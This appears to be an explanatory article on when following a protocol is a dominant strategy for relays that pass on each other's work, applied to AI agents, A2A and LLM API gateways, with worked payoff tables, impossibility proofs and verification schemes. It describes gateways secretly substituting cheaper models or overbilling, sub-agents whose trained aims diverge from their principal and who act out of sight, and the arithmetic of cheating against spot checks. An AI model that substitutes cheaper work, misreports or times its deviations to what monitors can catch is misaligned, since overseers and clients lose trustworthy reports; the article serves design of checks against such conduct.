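# When following the protocol is a dominant strategy for self-interested agents that relay each other's work

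## What does it mean for protocol-following to be a dominant strategy?

A protocol is a set of rules for a joint task. The rules specify what each participant should do with whatever reaches it, who pays whom, and when. When the participants belong to different owners, each can weigh its own costs and rewards and decide whether to comply. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested participants like these. A designer has the least to worry about when following the protocol is a *dominant strategy*, which means that a participant does at least as well by following it as by doing anything else, whatever the other participants do.

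The participants are relays, which receive a task, a message or finished work from one agent and are supposed to pass it on to another. The client is the party that starts the task and pays for the result. Much of the theory comes from research on computer networks, where a company's routers carry other companies' traffic even though the company might prefer not to. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that act on somebody's behalf, are now in a similar position.

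Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, describe a restaurant's manager agent that has to find an urgent ingredient. It acts as an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a job and hands parts of it to other agents, here the suppliers'. The agents communicate over A2A (Agent2Agent), an open standard for delegating tasks between different vendors' agents. A2A already runs in production in supply chains and financial services, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). A supplier's agent may in turn call its own tools, such as a price list, and return their output to the restaurant. It is then a relay too, and the restaurant sees only what comes back. A gateway, which sells access to many vendors' models through a single connection, is a simpler relay. It forwards each request to the model the customer named and sends back the answer.

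### How a relay can deviate

A relay can drop an item and hope that nobody works out where it went missing. It can delay the item, for example by serving better-paying customers first. It can alter the content, cut part of it, or substitute cheaper work for what the client asked for. If its pay depends on the cost it reports, it can misreport that cost.

Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, divide the actions of a network's members into passing messages, computing, and revealing private information. A member can deviate in the first by dropping, delaying or altering messages, in the second by substituting easier work, and in the third by reporting a false cost. The distinction matters because older mechanism design assumed a trusted centre, such as an auctioneer, who collects reports and works out the result. Under that assumption,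 a participant can cheat only by lying about its private information. Without a trusted centre, participants also carry the messages and do the computation, which gives them new ways to cheat. A protocol is a *faithful implementation* if its participants have no incentive to deviate in any of these three kinds of action.

Commercial gateways show what several of these deviations would look like from the outside. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers to recognise models by their answers and then sent the same questions to ten gateways. When they requested GPT-5, the classifier identified 97% of answers from the vendor's own endpoint as GPT-5's, but only 13% of answers from one gateway. In a long test conversation with GPT-4o, the official service still recalled earlier details at the 24th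 turn in all five runs, but one gateway did so in only one run. That gateway may have used a weaker model or silently shortened the conversation. Most bills matched the published prices, but one gateway charged 62.8% more than its prices and reported usage implied.

None of this proves intent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) lists misconfiguration and cost control alongside misrepresentation as possible causes. It also distinguishes *substitution*, where a gateway replaces the advertised model on every request, from *dilution*, where it does so on only some. Dilution is harder to catch because most of the answers do come from the advertised model.

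The motive is easier to establish than the intent. Game theory sums up what an agent cares about in a single number, its utility, and for a relay the simplest version is

utility = payment received − cost incurred.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that a seller charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open-source model. If the match is correct, the seller kept the money it saved by running the cheaper model.

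### A chain with two relays

Suppose a client sends a task to relay A. A should forward it to relay B, and B should forward it to a specialist, which always does the work and sends the result directly to the client. Forwarding costs a relay 4. The client pays each relay 10 if the result arrives and nothing otherwise. The client can see only whether a result arrived.

A has to decide before it knows what B will do. Its utility in each case is as follows.

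| | B forwards | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **A forwards** | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| **A drops** | 0 | 0 |

A does better by forwarding if B forwards (6 against 0), but by dropping if B drops, because forwarding would then cost A 4 and earn nothing. Forwarding is therefore not a dominant strategy for A. A bigger reward would not change this. If the client promised 1,000 on delivery, A would gain 996 when both forward but would still lose 4 by forwarding when B drops. An impossibility theorem extends this result to other payment rules when nobody can trace a failure.

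B is better off, but only because it is next to a reliable specialist. Once B has the task, it gets 6 for forwarding it and 0 for dropping it. If A never sends the task, B gets 0 either way. Forwarding is therefore never worse for B and sometimes better. If the specialist sometimes failed, B would face the same kind of choice as A.

### The solution concepts, and what each asks an agent to believe

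A strategy specifies what an agent will do in every situation it might face, including situations that never arise. For example, "forward the task if it arrives" is a strategy for B even in a run where A drops the task. A *solution concept* is a criterion for identifying which strategies, or combinations of strategies, rational agents might play. Solution concepts differ in what they require an agent to believe about the others, and how useful a guarantee is in practice depends on those requirements.

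Dominance assumes the least about agents. Write u(s, t) for an agent's utility when it plays s and the other agents' strategies are t. A strategy s* is dominant if u(s*, t) ≥ u(s, t) for every alternative s and every t. It is *strictly* dominant if the inequality is always strict, and *weakly* dominant if, for each alternative s, the inequality is strict for at least one t. B's forwarding is weakly dominant. An agent with a dominant strategy needs to understand only its own payoffs. As Shneidman and Parkes point out, it need not know the others' private information or even believe that they are rational. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) applies the same standard to language-model agents, requiring that telling the truth be a best response regardless of the other agents' strategies.

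Weak dominance allows ties, in which an agent does equally well by following the protocol or ignoring it and so has no reason to follow it. Shneidman and Parkes deal with ties by assuming that agents have a little goodwill and do what the designer suggests unless they strictly prefer something else. This assumption is mild for people who install software and leave the settings alone.

Breaking a protocol can also be a dominant strategy. Domingo-Ferrer, Soria-Comas and Ciobotaru (2015), in *Co-Utility*, give the example of two users, Alice and Bob, who send data through the same router. TCP, the Internet's transmission protocol, requires each to slow down when the line is congested. If both obey, each gets 2 units of bandwidth. If only Bob cheats, he gets 3 and Alice gets 1. If both cheat, each gets 1, half of what they would get if both obeyed. Cheating is dominant, but only weakly on these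 figures, because when Bob cheats, Alice gets 1 whether or not she cheats too.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. In the chain, both relays forwarding is a Nash equilibrium, because either relay's payoff would fall from 6 to 0 if it dropped the task. Both relays dropping is also a Nash equilibrium. If B plans to drop, A's payoff would fall from 0 to −4 if it forwarded, and B gains nothing by planning to forward, because the task never reaches it. A therefore has reason to forward only if it expects B to forward, and it gains only if that expectation is correct. *Counterfactuals, Belief Changes, and Equilibrium Refinements* (1993) describes the strong assumptions usually used to justify such an expectation: players are rational, know one another's available strategies and payoffs, and have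 common knowledge of all this, which means that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Real relays seldom know one another's costs. In an *ex post Nash equilibrium*, following the protocol is each agent's best choice whatever private information the agents have, provided the others follow it too. Suppose each relay's forwarding cost is between 1 and 9 and known only to that relay. If B forwards, A earns at least 1 by forwarding, whatever B's cost is, and the same is true for B. Both forwarding is then an ex post equilibrium. It would not be one if costs could reach 12, since a relay with that cost would lose 2 on every delivery. Relays don't need to know one another's costs under this concept, but in Shneidman and Parkes's account their rationality must still be common knowledge. They accept this assumption in order to do without a trusted centre, because arbitrary misbehaviour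 by some participants would probably undermine the others' incentives.

Because B moves after A, A has a further reason to expect B to forward the task. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium from every point that the game could reach. Mutual dropping is not subgame-perfect, because it depends on B's plan to drop a task that it never receives. If the task did arrive, B would give up 6 by dropping it. B would therefore forward the task, so A forwards it too, and only the good equilibrium remains. This reasoning requires A to believe that B will act in its own interest at a point that B may not expect to reach, and to know B's payoffs well enough to predict its choice.

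*Iterated removal of dominated strategies* gives the same answer. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative is better in every case, and weakly dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. The method removes dominated strategies, then repeats the process on the smaller game until none are left. Removing only strictly dominated strategies eliminates nothing in the chain, because B does equally well by dropping or forwarding whenever A drops. If one also removes weakly dominated strategies, B's dropping is eliminated first. A then gets 6 from forwarding and 0 from dropping, so A's dropping is eliminated too. In other games, the order in which one removes weakly dominated strategies can change what remains.

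Each round of removal requires another layer of belief. A must believe that B is rational. If a third relay, C, sits between B and the specialist, A must also believe that B believes that C is rational, and longer chains require more layers. *Epistemic foundations of game theory* (Bonanno, 2012) covers the unlimited case, called common belief of rationality, for games where players move simultaneously and games where they move in turn.

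### Why designers want dominance

A relay with a dominant strategy doesn't have to predict what other relays will do, but A in the two-relay chain does. If A thinks that B will forward with probability p, A's expected payoff from forwarding is 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.4. If A has heard bad things about B, or nothing at all, it may reasonably drop the task, even though both would have earned 6 by forwarding it. The subgame-perfect argument that B will forward applies to a rational B with a cost of 4. B can fail to forward because its server is broken or its cost is unexpectedly high, and A then loses 4.

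Dominance also spares the agents a choice between equilibria. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues observe that when there are several, the solution concept doesn't determine which will emerge. Shneidman and Parkes are less worried about this. They argue that some participants will simply run the protocol-following software a designer hands out, which leads the rest towards the same equilibrium. In the example, if more than 40% of the relays that A might meet run the default and forward, A does better by forwarding even if all the others drop. This argument is good for a network in which everybody installs the same program, but weaker for agents that separate firms build for themselves. Jones and Blount present that independence as the point of A2A, under which the remote agent decides how to complete the work behind its own endpoint.

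### When the question does not arise

If one owner controls every agent and they all share its goal, they need no incentive to follow the protocol. The owner both bears the cost of 4 and pays the reward of 10, and a dropped task is a bug rather than a strategic choice. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how Eon, a cloud data company, built an assistant out of several agents and put three of its own specialist agents behind A2A. Those agents use the same standard as the restaurant and its suppliers, but Eon can simply tell them to forward tasks as long as they seek only what Eon wants.

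Common ownership does not guarantee the shared goal, however. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that a sub-agent may have a different objective from its principal, whoever gave it the task, and private information about its own intermediate steps, so it may act in ways the principal cannot see. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) raises the same possibility for any agent that takes part in a market on somebody's behalf. The utilities in the table must therefore be those of whatever chooses the relay's action. For a gateway company, payment minus cost is a fair approximation. For an agent that training left with a different aim, 6 and −4 may be the wrong numbers, and a protocol that makes forwarding dominant for the company may not do so for the agent.

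## Why is forwarding never dominant when a failure cannot be traced?

In the two-relay chain, where the client pays only on delivery, A loses 4 whenever it forwards a task that B then drops. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2005) proved in *On Designing Incentive-Compatible Routing and Forwarding Protocols in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* that no protocol, whatever its payment rule, can make forwarding dominant in general. Shneidman and Parkes had suspected that misbehaviour by others can undermine a node's incentives, and this theorem proves it for forwarding.

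An ad hoc wireless network is a group of devices, such as laptops, that carry one another's radio traffic without masts or cables. A packet, the unit in which data travels, may pass through several strangers' devices between its source and destination. Routing determines which devices, or nodes, form the path, and forwarding is carrying packets along it. Earlier research had studied one or the other, but Zhong and colleagues studied both together.

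### The proof

In the model, each node's owner controls it and can depart from the protocol at any point. Sending a packet has a cost, such as battery power. The system sets each node's payment, and the node's utility is again that payment minus its cost. A *forwarding-dominant protocol* chooses a path of nodes, tells them always to forward, and makes doing so a dominant strategy for each. The theorem is that no such protocol exists, and the proof is by contradiction.

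1. Suppose there is a forwarding-dominant protocol. It has to work wherever the nodes happen to be, so place them in such a way that node i is on the chosen path and only one other node, j, can hear i.
2. Number the packets from 0, and let j act as if packet 0 never came. It doesn't forward the packet or acknowledge it, and whatever it reports later fits that story.
3. Compare what happens when i sends packet 0 with what happens when i keeps it. If i sends it, only j hears, and j behaves as though it had heard nothing. If i keeps it, j really has heard nothing and behaves in the same way. The rest of the network, including whoever sets the payments, therefore receives the same signals in both cases.
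4. Node i's payment must then be the same in both cases. Call it p, and call the cost of sending c. Node i gets p − c if it sends the packet and p if it keeps it. Since c is positive, i does better by keeping it, so forwarding was not dominant after all.

Node i's report that it sent the packet doesn't prove that it did, because i could make the same report and claim its money after keeping the packet. The node that handed packet 0 to i must be nearby, but it can't always serve as a second listener, because radio links don't always work in both directions. A powerful transmitter can reach a weak one whose own signal doesn't reach back.

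The proof carries over to the chain with A as node i and B as node j. If B discards whatever A sends and reports nothing, the client can't tell whether A forwarded the task or dropped it. The client therefore pays A the same amount w in both cases, which could be 0, 10, or a negative number if the client charges a fine. A ends up with w − 4 if it forwarded the task and w if it dropped it, so dropping saves A 4 whatever w is.

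Under payment on delivery, A does better by forwarding when B forwards, so dropping isn't dominant either, and A has no dominant strategy.

### The same argument for any costly job

Nothing in the argument is special to radio, or even to forwarding. Let t stand for what everybody else does, and let r be the record, meaning everything that reaches whoever decides A's pay, including A's own account of itself. The record depends on A's conduct and on t. A payment rule P turns each record into a sum of money. If doing the job costs A an amount c more than skipping it, then doing the job is dominant only if

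P(r(A does the job, t)) − P(r(A skips it, t)) ≥ c for every t.

Suppose that for some t the two records are identical. The left-hand side is then zero for every P, and the condition fails. The general form of the theorem is that if some behaviour of the others makes the record the same whether or not a relay did its costly job, no payment rule makes doing the job dominant. Paying by lottery doesn't help, because the odds can depend only on the record. The result also holds whether the reward is money, future business or continued access to the network, as long as whoever grants it can base the decision only on that record.

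An agent can also gain by skipping its work when the task succeeds. Suppose the restaurant looking for an urgent ingredient asks A to compare suppliers' prices and send a shortlist to B, which places the order. Comparing prices costs A 4, and the restaurant pays A 10 when the ingredient arrives. B ignores the shortlist and orders from its usual supplier. The ingredient arrives and everybody gets paid. Nothing the restaurant can see shows whether A compared the prices, so A ends up with 6 if it did and 10 if it made the shortlist up.

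It is tempting to conclude that any difference in the record would be enough, but the difference also has to point reliably in one direction. Imagine that B must send the client a note reading "yes" or "no" to say whether A forwarded the task. An honest B writes the truth and a lying B writes the opposite, so in both cases A's conduct changes the note. For forwarding to be dominant, "yes" must earn A at least 4 more than "no" when B is honest, and "no" must earn it at least 4 more than "yes" when B lies:

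P(yes) ≥ P(no) + 4 and P(no) ≥ P(yes) + 4.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 8, so they cannot both hold. A needs evidence which B can neither withhold nor reverse, and forwarding becomes dominant if that evidence is of the right kind.

### Raising the fee, paying in advance, fining everyone

A client that keeps losing tasks will probably try to fix the problem by changing how it pays. The table shows A's utility under four payment rules when B discards everything.

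| Payment rule | A forwards | A drops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on delivery | −4 | 0 |
| 1,000 on delivery | −4 | 0 |
| 10 in advance | 6 | 10 |
| Fine of 50 for every relay if the task fails | −54 | −50 |

The gap between the columns is 4 in every row, because B's conduct hides the only thing that the client wants to pay for.

A higher fee still makes A more willing to forward. With a fee of R on delivery, forwarding is worthwhile for A when it thinks B will forward with a probability above 4/R, so raising the fee from 10 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 40% to 0.4%. If the result is worth 1,000 per relay to the client, it can therefore get A to forward even when A strongly doubts that B will. But the threshold never reaches zero, and for forwarding to be dominant, it would have to be worthwhile even if A were certain that B would drop the task.

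Paying A in advance removes its risk of going unpaid, but also removes its reason to work. A keeps the 10 whatever happens, so it earns 10 by dropping the task and only 6 by forwarding it, even when B would forward it too. Such payments can also distort the choice of relays. In *Hidden-Action in Multi-Hop Routing*, Feldman, Chuang and colleagues consider a sender that picks the path with the lowest declared costs. If that sender paid anything for a failed delivery, a node could declare a tiny cost to get itself chosen, drop every packet and keep the money.

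Fining the whole chain looks more promising, since it is sure to hit the culprit. Economists have studied this idea in teams. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that free riding creates a role for an outsider, who can run a pay scheme that does not balance the team's budget. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why, using a team whose members can see their total output but not one another's effort. If one member slacks, nobody knows who it was, so each member's pay has to fall by enough to deter that member from slacking. But a team that shares out exactly what it earns can cut total pay only by the amount of output lost, which is too little, so no such sharing rule makes efficient effort even a Nash equilibrium.

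Border's solution lets some of the money go to waste. Each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. For example, suppose two members' output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of a costs a²/2. The pair does best when each puts in 1, for an output of 2 and a cost of ½ each. If they split the output evenly, each gets only half of what its extra effort produces, so it stops at ½. If each is instead promised a bonus of 0.8 when output reaches 2, a member whose partner puts in 1 nets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by also putting in 1. Putting in less would forfeit the bonus and net at most 0, so it is an equilibrium for both to put in 1.

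Contributing is not a dominant strategy under the group penalty. If the other member puts in nothing, reaching 2 alone costs 2 and brings in 0.8, so a member does better by also putting in nothing. Like A, each member has to guess what its partner will do. In the relay chain, the client is the outsider and can keep the fines, so Holmstrom's budget problem doesn't arise. The lack of information that Zhong and colleagues identified remains, because loosening the budget doesn't fix it.

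### What the proof takes for granted

This result holds only if forwarding costs A something. If it cost nothing, payment on delivery would give A 10 for forwarding and 0 for dropping when B forwards, and 0 either way when B drops. Forwarding would then be weakly dominant, and a little goodwill would be enough to make A forward when the payoffs are equal. *Experiences Applying Game Theory to System Design* (Mahajan, Rodrig and colleagues, 2004) counts energy and bandwidth among the costs of carrying a stranger's packets. For a program that passes on a short text, the cost may be so close to zero that its owner would never bother to deviate. If the program has to run an expensive model before passing on the answer, skipping that work saves enough to be worthwhile.

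The result also requires that relays be able to misbehave, which tamper-proof hardware could prevent. If A's device could only forward, A would have no choice for a payment to influence. If instead every relay after A could only forward and the links never failed, payment on delivery would make forwarding dominant for A, as it does for B when B is next to a reliable specialist.

Sealed hardware could also help by counting packets. If a counter inside A's device advanced only when the device transmitted a packet, it would record A's transmissions regardless of what B did, and the client could pay A by the count. An earlier pricing scheme for Internet routing, by Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou, Sami and Shenker, pays relays according to similar counters. Feldman and colleagues point out that the scheme simply assumes a relay will not advance its counter without carrying the traffic. To enforce that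 assumption with hardware, a designer would have to protect everything up to the antenna, since an owner who can't rewrite the program may still be able to shield the radio.

The last assumption is that no one can reliably observe what each relay does. Feldman and colleagues start from the same problem, that the endpoints often see only whether a packet arrived and can't tell which node was responsible if it didn't. Even a monitor that shows where a packet disappeared may not show whether the relay dropped it on purpose or lost it to congestion or interference. In their model, forwarding is a dominant strategy when the payer can observe each hop, but only an equilibrium when the payer sees just the final outcome.

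Radio seems to provide such observation automatically, because a node's neighbours can often overhear what it sends. Mahajan and colleagues designed a protocol called Catch that relies on this. Nodes watch whether their neighbours forward packets, and when they detect a cheat, all of its neighbours cut it off from the network. A cheat might try to avoid forwarding by pretending that it can't hear some of its neighbours, so Catch has nodes send test messages that hide the sender's identity. The cheat wants to stay connected to at least one neighbour and can't tell who sent each message, so it has to answer them all.

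Mahajan and colleagues first wanted a provable guarantee that cheating would never be profitable. They gave up on this for other reasons, mainly because nodes differ greatly in how much they send and how many forwarding requests they receive. They designed Catch for a largely cooperative network and accepted that cheating might sometimes be profitable. The theorem shows why overhearing could not have provided that guarantee. A neighbour that overhears a transmission is also autonomous and may not report what it heard. If B discards the packet and no neighbour within range reports hearing it, A's payment is again the same whether or not it forwarded the packet. In the network used in the proof, the only listener is the node whose conduct is in doubt.

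If the client, which is outside the game, could reliably hear A transmit, it could pay A for transmitting regardless of what B did afterwards. The theorem is consistent with this exception, because it rules out only a protocol that makes forwarding dominant wherever the nodes are.

### Would B really throw the task away?

The proof relies on a B that discards the task even though, under payment on delivery, it gives up 6 by doing so and gets nothing in return. Shneidman and Parkes treat selfish misbehaviour as a separate kind of failure because it is predictable, since a selfish node deviates only to increase its own utility. On that view, a designer has little reason to protect A against a partner that acts against its own interest.

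That is a fair argument for a weaker guarantee, but it doesn't make forwarding dominant, because a dominant strategy must be best for A even when B acts against its own interest. If A assumes B won't do that, A is relying on a belief about B, which dominance is supposed to make unnecessary.

The belief can also be wrong for ordinary reasons. A server may crash, which looks exactly like B's silence in the proof, or B may compete with A for the client's business and gain more than 6 from making A look unreliable.

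Shneidman and Parkes face a similar limit with cost reports. Reporting its costs truthfully may be a relay's dominant strategy if everyone else computes and passes messages faithfully, but it still has to judge whether they will.

The objection is a reason not to read the theorem as a prediction that relays will drop things. A relay with good reason to trust the next one may forward every time, and the theorem is compatible with a network in which nothing ever goes missing. Because of their result, Zhong and colleagues defined a less demanding standard, the cooperation-optimal protocol, and designed a protocol called Corsac to meet it.

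## What evidence can make forwarding dominant?

Forwarding is dominant for relay A if the client has evidence that depends reliably on A's own conduct, whatever B does afterwards. The evidence doesn't have to be perfect, because a bigger payment can make up for some errors.

Suppose the client receives a signal, such as a receipt or a monitor's report, and uses it to decide whether to credit A with forwarding. Let a be the probability that A gets credit if it forwards the task, and b the probability that it gets credit if it drops the task. With credit, A receives a fee F. Without credit, it pays a penalty L. Forwarding costs c. A's expected utility is

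- aF − (1 − a)L − c if it forwards,
- bF − (1 − b)L if it drops.

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that forwarding is at least as good as dropping when

(a − b)(F + L) ≥ c.

The fee and the penalty appear only as a sum, because A both receives the fee and avoids the penalty when it is credited. If a = 0.95, b = 0.15 and c = 4, then a − b = 0.8, so F + L must be at least 5.

Forwarding is dominant only if the inequality holds whatever the other agents do. B's behaviour may change both a and b, so the client has to plan for the smallest gap between them that B can cause. If B could shrink the gap from 0.8 to 0.1 by being obstructive, F + L would have to be 40. If B could shrink it to zero, no value of F + L would be enough, which is the impossibility result again.

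A must also be willing to take the job in the first place. Suppose the client splits the 5 into a fee of 3 and a penalty of 2. A then expects to lose 1.25 whether it forwards or drops, so it would turn the job down. To break even by forwarding, A needs

aF − (1 − a)L ≥ c,

which a fee of 4.25 and a penalty of 0.75 just satisfy. Feldman and colleagues impose both conditions on their contracts, under the names incentive compatibility and individual rationality. A relay that knows nothing about B will want the second condition to hold under B's worst behaviour too.

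### When the next relay withholds the receipt

The obvious evidence is a receipt that B signs when the task arrives. A cannot forge B's digital signature, so b is 0. If B signs for everything it receives, a is close to 1 and an F + L of about 4 is enough. But if B refuses to sign, a also falls to 0, because the client sees no receipt whether A forwarded the task or dropped it.

B may have good reasons to refuse to sign a receipt. Signing makes B answerable for the task, so B is better off refusing if it plans to drop the task. B could also demand almost F + L for its signature, because the receipt is worth F + L to A once A has spent 4 on forwarding. Fining B for a missing receipt doesn't solve the problem, because the client can't tell whether B refused to sign or never received the task. A could then get an honest B fined by sending it nothing.

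A could insist on getting the receipt before it hands over the task. But A could then keep both, so a careful B would refuse. Each wants the other to go first, which is the problem of *fair exchange*. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, lists three requirements for a solution. First, if both parties follow the protocol and want the exchange, each gets the item it wanted. Second, the exchange always ends for a party that follows the protocol, in either success or cancellation. Third, an honest party loses nothing of value if the other party cheats.

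A simultaneous swap would meet these requirements, but a network can't provide one. Sending an item takes time, and either party can stop partway through. If message delays have no limit, A also can't tell whether B has stopped or is just slow. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even in a synchronous network, where delays have a known limit, fair exchange is impossible unless there is some process that every participant trusts in advance.

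A trusted third party could collect the task and the receipt, check both, and pass them on, but it would have to handle every exchange. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a protocol for exchanging signatures that needs the third party only when somebody cheats or crashes. In their protocol, either player can force a fair and timely end to the exchange without the other's cooperation.

Relay A could use the same idea. It would send the task to B and wait for the receipt. If none came, it would deposit a copy of the task with the third party, which would check the copy against the client's description, hold it for B to collect, and give A a substitute receipt. A would then get its credit even if B refused to send a receipt, but it couldn't get the substitute without handing over the task. If the deposit cost A another 1, the worst-case cost of forwarding would rise from 4 to 5, and F + L would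 have to cover it.

Without such a third party, A might have to go to court. Pagnia and colleagues rank this below fairness that the system provides automatically, because lawsuits are expensive and their outcomes uncertain, and in most countries it was unclear what a court would accept as proof. In the inequality, a would then be A's chance of winning, and the legal fees would add to c.

### Evidence the next relay cannot suppress

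An independent witness can report that A forwarded the task even if B keeps quiet. Milan, Jaramillo and Srikant study wireless networks that, like Catch, rely on nodes overhearing their neighbours. When two packets collide, a listener may miss a correct transmission and mark down the node that sent it, so collisions lower a even when everybody is honest. If the witness missed one transmission in five because of collisions and never reported a false one, the gap would be 0.8 and an F + L of 5 would still work. But if B could cause collisions at will, it could lower a to b again.

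With a shared log, nobody has to be listening at the right moment. Suppose A encrypts the task so that only B can read it, and posts it to a log that nobody can edit or delete from. Posting the task is then the same as forwarding it, and B can't undo it. Posting only a fingerprint of the task, a short code computed from its contents, gives much weaker evidence. The fingerprint shows that A had the task, but A could post it and never send the task itself, so b would rise to a.

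Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, combine a log with receipts in their design for a market where strangers rent out their graphics cards to run AI models. A gateway passes jobs to the workers who own the cards. Before each job, the gateway signs an agreement, and the worker keeps a copy. After the job, both sign a receipt. If the gateway refuses to sign, the worker can open a dispute, using the agreement and its own signed record of completion. In the early stages of the plan, the market's operator decides disputes. The operator may also run the gateway, so a worker that distrusts the operator gains little from the right to complain.

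Trusted hardware has to be in A's machine rather than B's. A sealed component in B's machine could sign a receipt automatically whenever a task arrived, but B could unplug it. B has no access to a sealed counter in A's machine, though the client still has to trust the counter's manufacturer and be sure that A can't block the connection.

If each hop is checked, the client pays A when the task reaches B, even if it goes no further. If the link loses a fraction k of what A sends, then a = 1 − k and b = 0. Feldman and colleagues model such checks and set the fee at c/(1 − k) with no penalty, which comes to 4.21 for a cost of 4 and a loss rate of 5%. Relays with the same cost all get the same contract, because the fee no longer depends on how many relays come after them. The client's expected payment is the same as under their best contract without monitoring, so the checks give a stronger guarantee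 but save no money. Feldman and colleagues also assume that monitoring is free. The information about arrivals must come from somebody other than B, because B could withhold it, just as it could withhold a receipt.

### From delivery to quality

Perfect evidence of delivery doesn't show whether the work was good, since a relay can deliver a made-up shortlist of suppliers as promptly as a real one. Pagnia and colleagues mention a similar trick in which somebody who owes an identity card sends a weather forecast instead. A third party can easily tell an identity card from a weather forecast, but it can't tell a careful shortlist from an invented one without doing some of the work itself.

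Suppose that skimping saves A an amount g, and that the client catches it with probability s. If the client catches A, A loses the fee and pays the penalty. An honest relay always gets credit, so a = 1, and a relay that skimps gets credit unless the client catches it, so b = 1 − s. The condition becomes

F + L ≥ g/s.

With g = 3 and s = 0.05, F + L must be at least 60, so if the fee is 10, the penalty must be at least 50. If the relay could lose only that fee, the client would have to catch skimping at least 30% of the time.

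If the client also wrongly flags 1% of honest work, the gap falls from 0.05 to 0.04, and the required F + L rises to 75. An honest relay then loses 0.75 per job on average, and its fee has to cover that loss.

Chen (2026) derives the same threshold for insurance in the preprint *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*. In Chen's setup, a company that runs AI agents tells its insurer which model it uses, and the insurer offers better terms for more reliable models. The company could declare a reliable model and run a worse one. The insurer therefore checks whether the agents produce malformed output or attempt destructive actions about as often as it would expect from the declared model, and charges a penalty if they don't.

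For each declaration, Chen works out what every other model would gain from making it falsely, and divides that gain by the probability of detection. Truthful reporting is weakly dominant if and only if the penalty for a false declaration is at least the largest of these ratios. A smaller gain can require a larger penalty if the false declaration is harder to detect. If one model would gain 10 and the insurer would detect it half the time, a penalty of 20 is enough. If another would gain only 3 but the insurer would detect it 5% of the time, the penalty must be at least 60.

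If a false declaration is profitable and the insurer has no chance of detecting it, the expected penalty is zero, so no finite penalty can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. The insurer can improve its checks, stop offering terms for that model, or accept that some companies will lie. Chen also notes that companies may still not want to buy the insurance even if a penalty makes them truthful, so the participation condition can fail.

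The result is sound for the setting it describes, but that setting favors the insurer. It assumes that the insurer never flags a truthful company, takes the detection probabilities as given, and involves only one company at a time. In a chain of relays, other agents might be able to lower the probability of detection, so the penalty would have to be large enough for the lowest probability they could cause.

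### What a check costs

The client would hardly need the relay if it repeated every piece of work itself. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes a trilemma in which decentralised AI services can have only two of three things: cryptographic certainty that the right model produced an answer, a response in under a second, and negligible checking costs. Deterrence doesn't require that certainty. A relay has no reason to break the protocol to save 3 if it expects a 5% chance of losing 60 by doing so. The client can check the work after delivering the answer, as long as it can still collect the penalty.

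The cheapest approach is to rerun a random sample of jobs. In Lin and Zhang's scheme, the market holds back each worker's pay for a set period, and a worker caught cheating forfeits all its pending pay. A worker that does 2,000 jobs a day and waits seven days for payment has the pay for 14,000 jobs at stake. As long as honest work is profitable, cheating on one job gains the worker at most the pay for that job. If a rerun detects 90% of cheating, the market needs to rerun only about one job in 12,600. With a safety factor of two, this is 0.32 reruns per worker per day, and the number stays the same for busier workers because their pending pay grows with their workload.

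These figures depend heavily on the rate of false accusations. Let p be the fraction of jobs that the market reruns, d the chance that a rerun detects cheating, f the chance that it flags honest work, and E the pending pay, counted in jobs. Deterring a worker that could gain a full job's pay requires pdE ≥ 1. If honest workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income to false flags, pfE must be at most 0.01. Both conditions hold only if f is at most 1% of d. If d = 0.9, f can be at most 0.9%. Holding the pay for longer doesn't help, because a wrongly accused worker then also loses more.

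Nobody yet knows whether real checks are that accurate across different machines. Two agents that honestly run the same language model can get different answers on different hardware. Lin and Zhang sent 16 requests to a live network of this kind with the models' random word choice turned off, and each model's answers matched word for word. They acknowledge that the sample is too small to estimate a false-flag rate, and the same type of graphics card was reported for every request.

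Some checks take much less computation than a full rerun. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model partly on computers that the project didn't trust. Those computers recorded compact evidence of their calculations, which a verifier could check up to 100 times faster than they had generated the answers. Their operators didn't know which batches the verifier would check, so they had a reason to do all of them properly. *VeriLLM* (2025) reports that verification took 0.78% of inference time on average. Reducing its sampling rate from 1% to 0.2% raised the share of missed violations from under 0.01% to 1.6%. If those miss rates held against real cheats, the reduction in sampling would raise the penalty needed to offset a gain of 3 only from 3 to about 3.05.

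A provider may still profit from cheating even if it is very likely to be caught at least once. *IMMACULATE* (2026) considers a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a check that catches 1% of bad answers and never flags a good one. Checking about 3,000 random requests gives a 95% chance of catching the provider, however many requests it handles. But the provider's gain grows with the number of requests. If it handles a million and saves 3 on each one it cheats on, it gains 300,000. With a 95% chance of being caught, a single penalty at the end would have to be about 316,000 to offset that gain. Lin and Zhang's scheme avoids this problem because the amount at stake grows with the amount of work.

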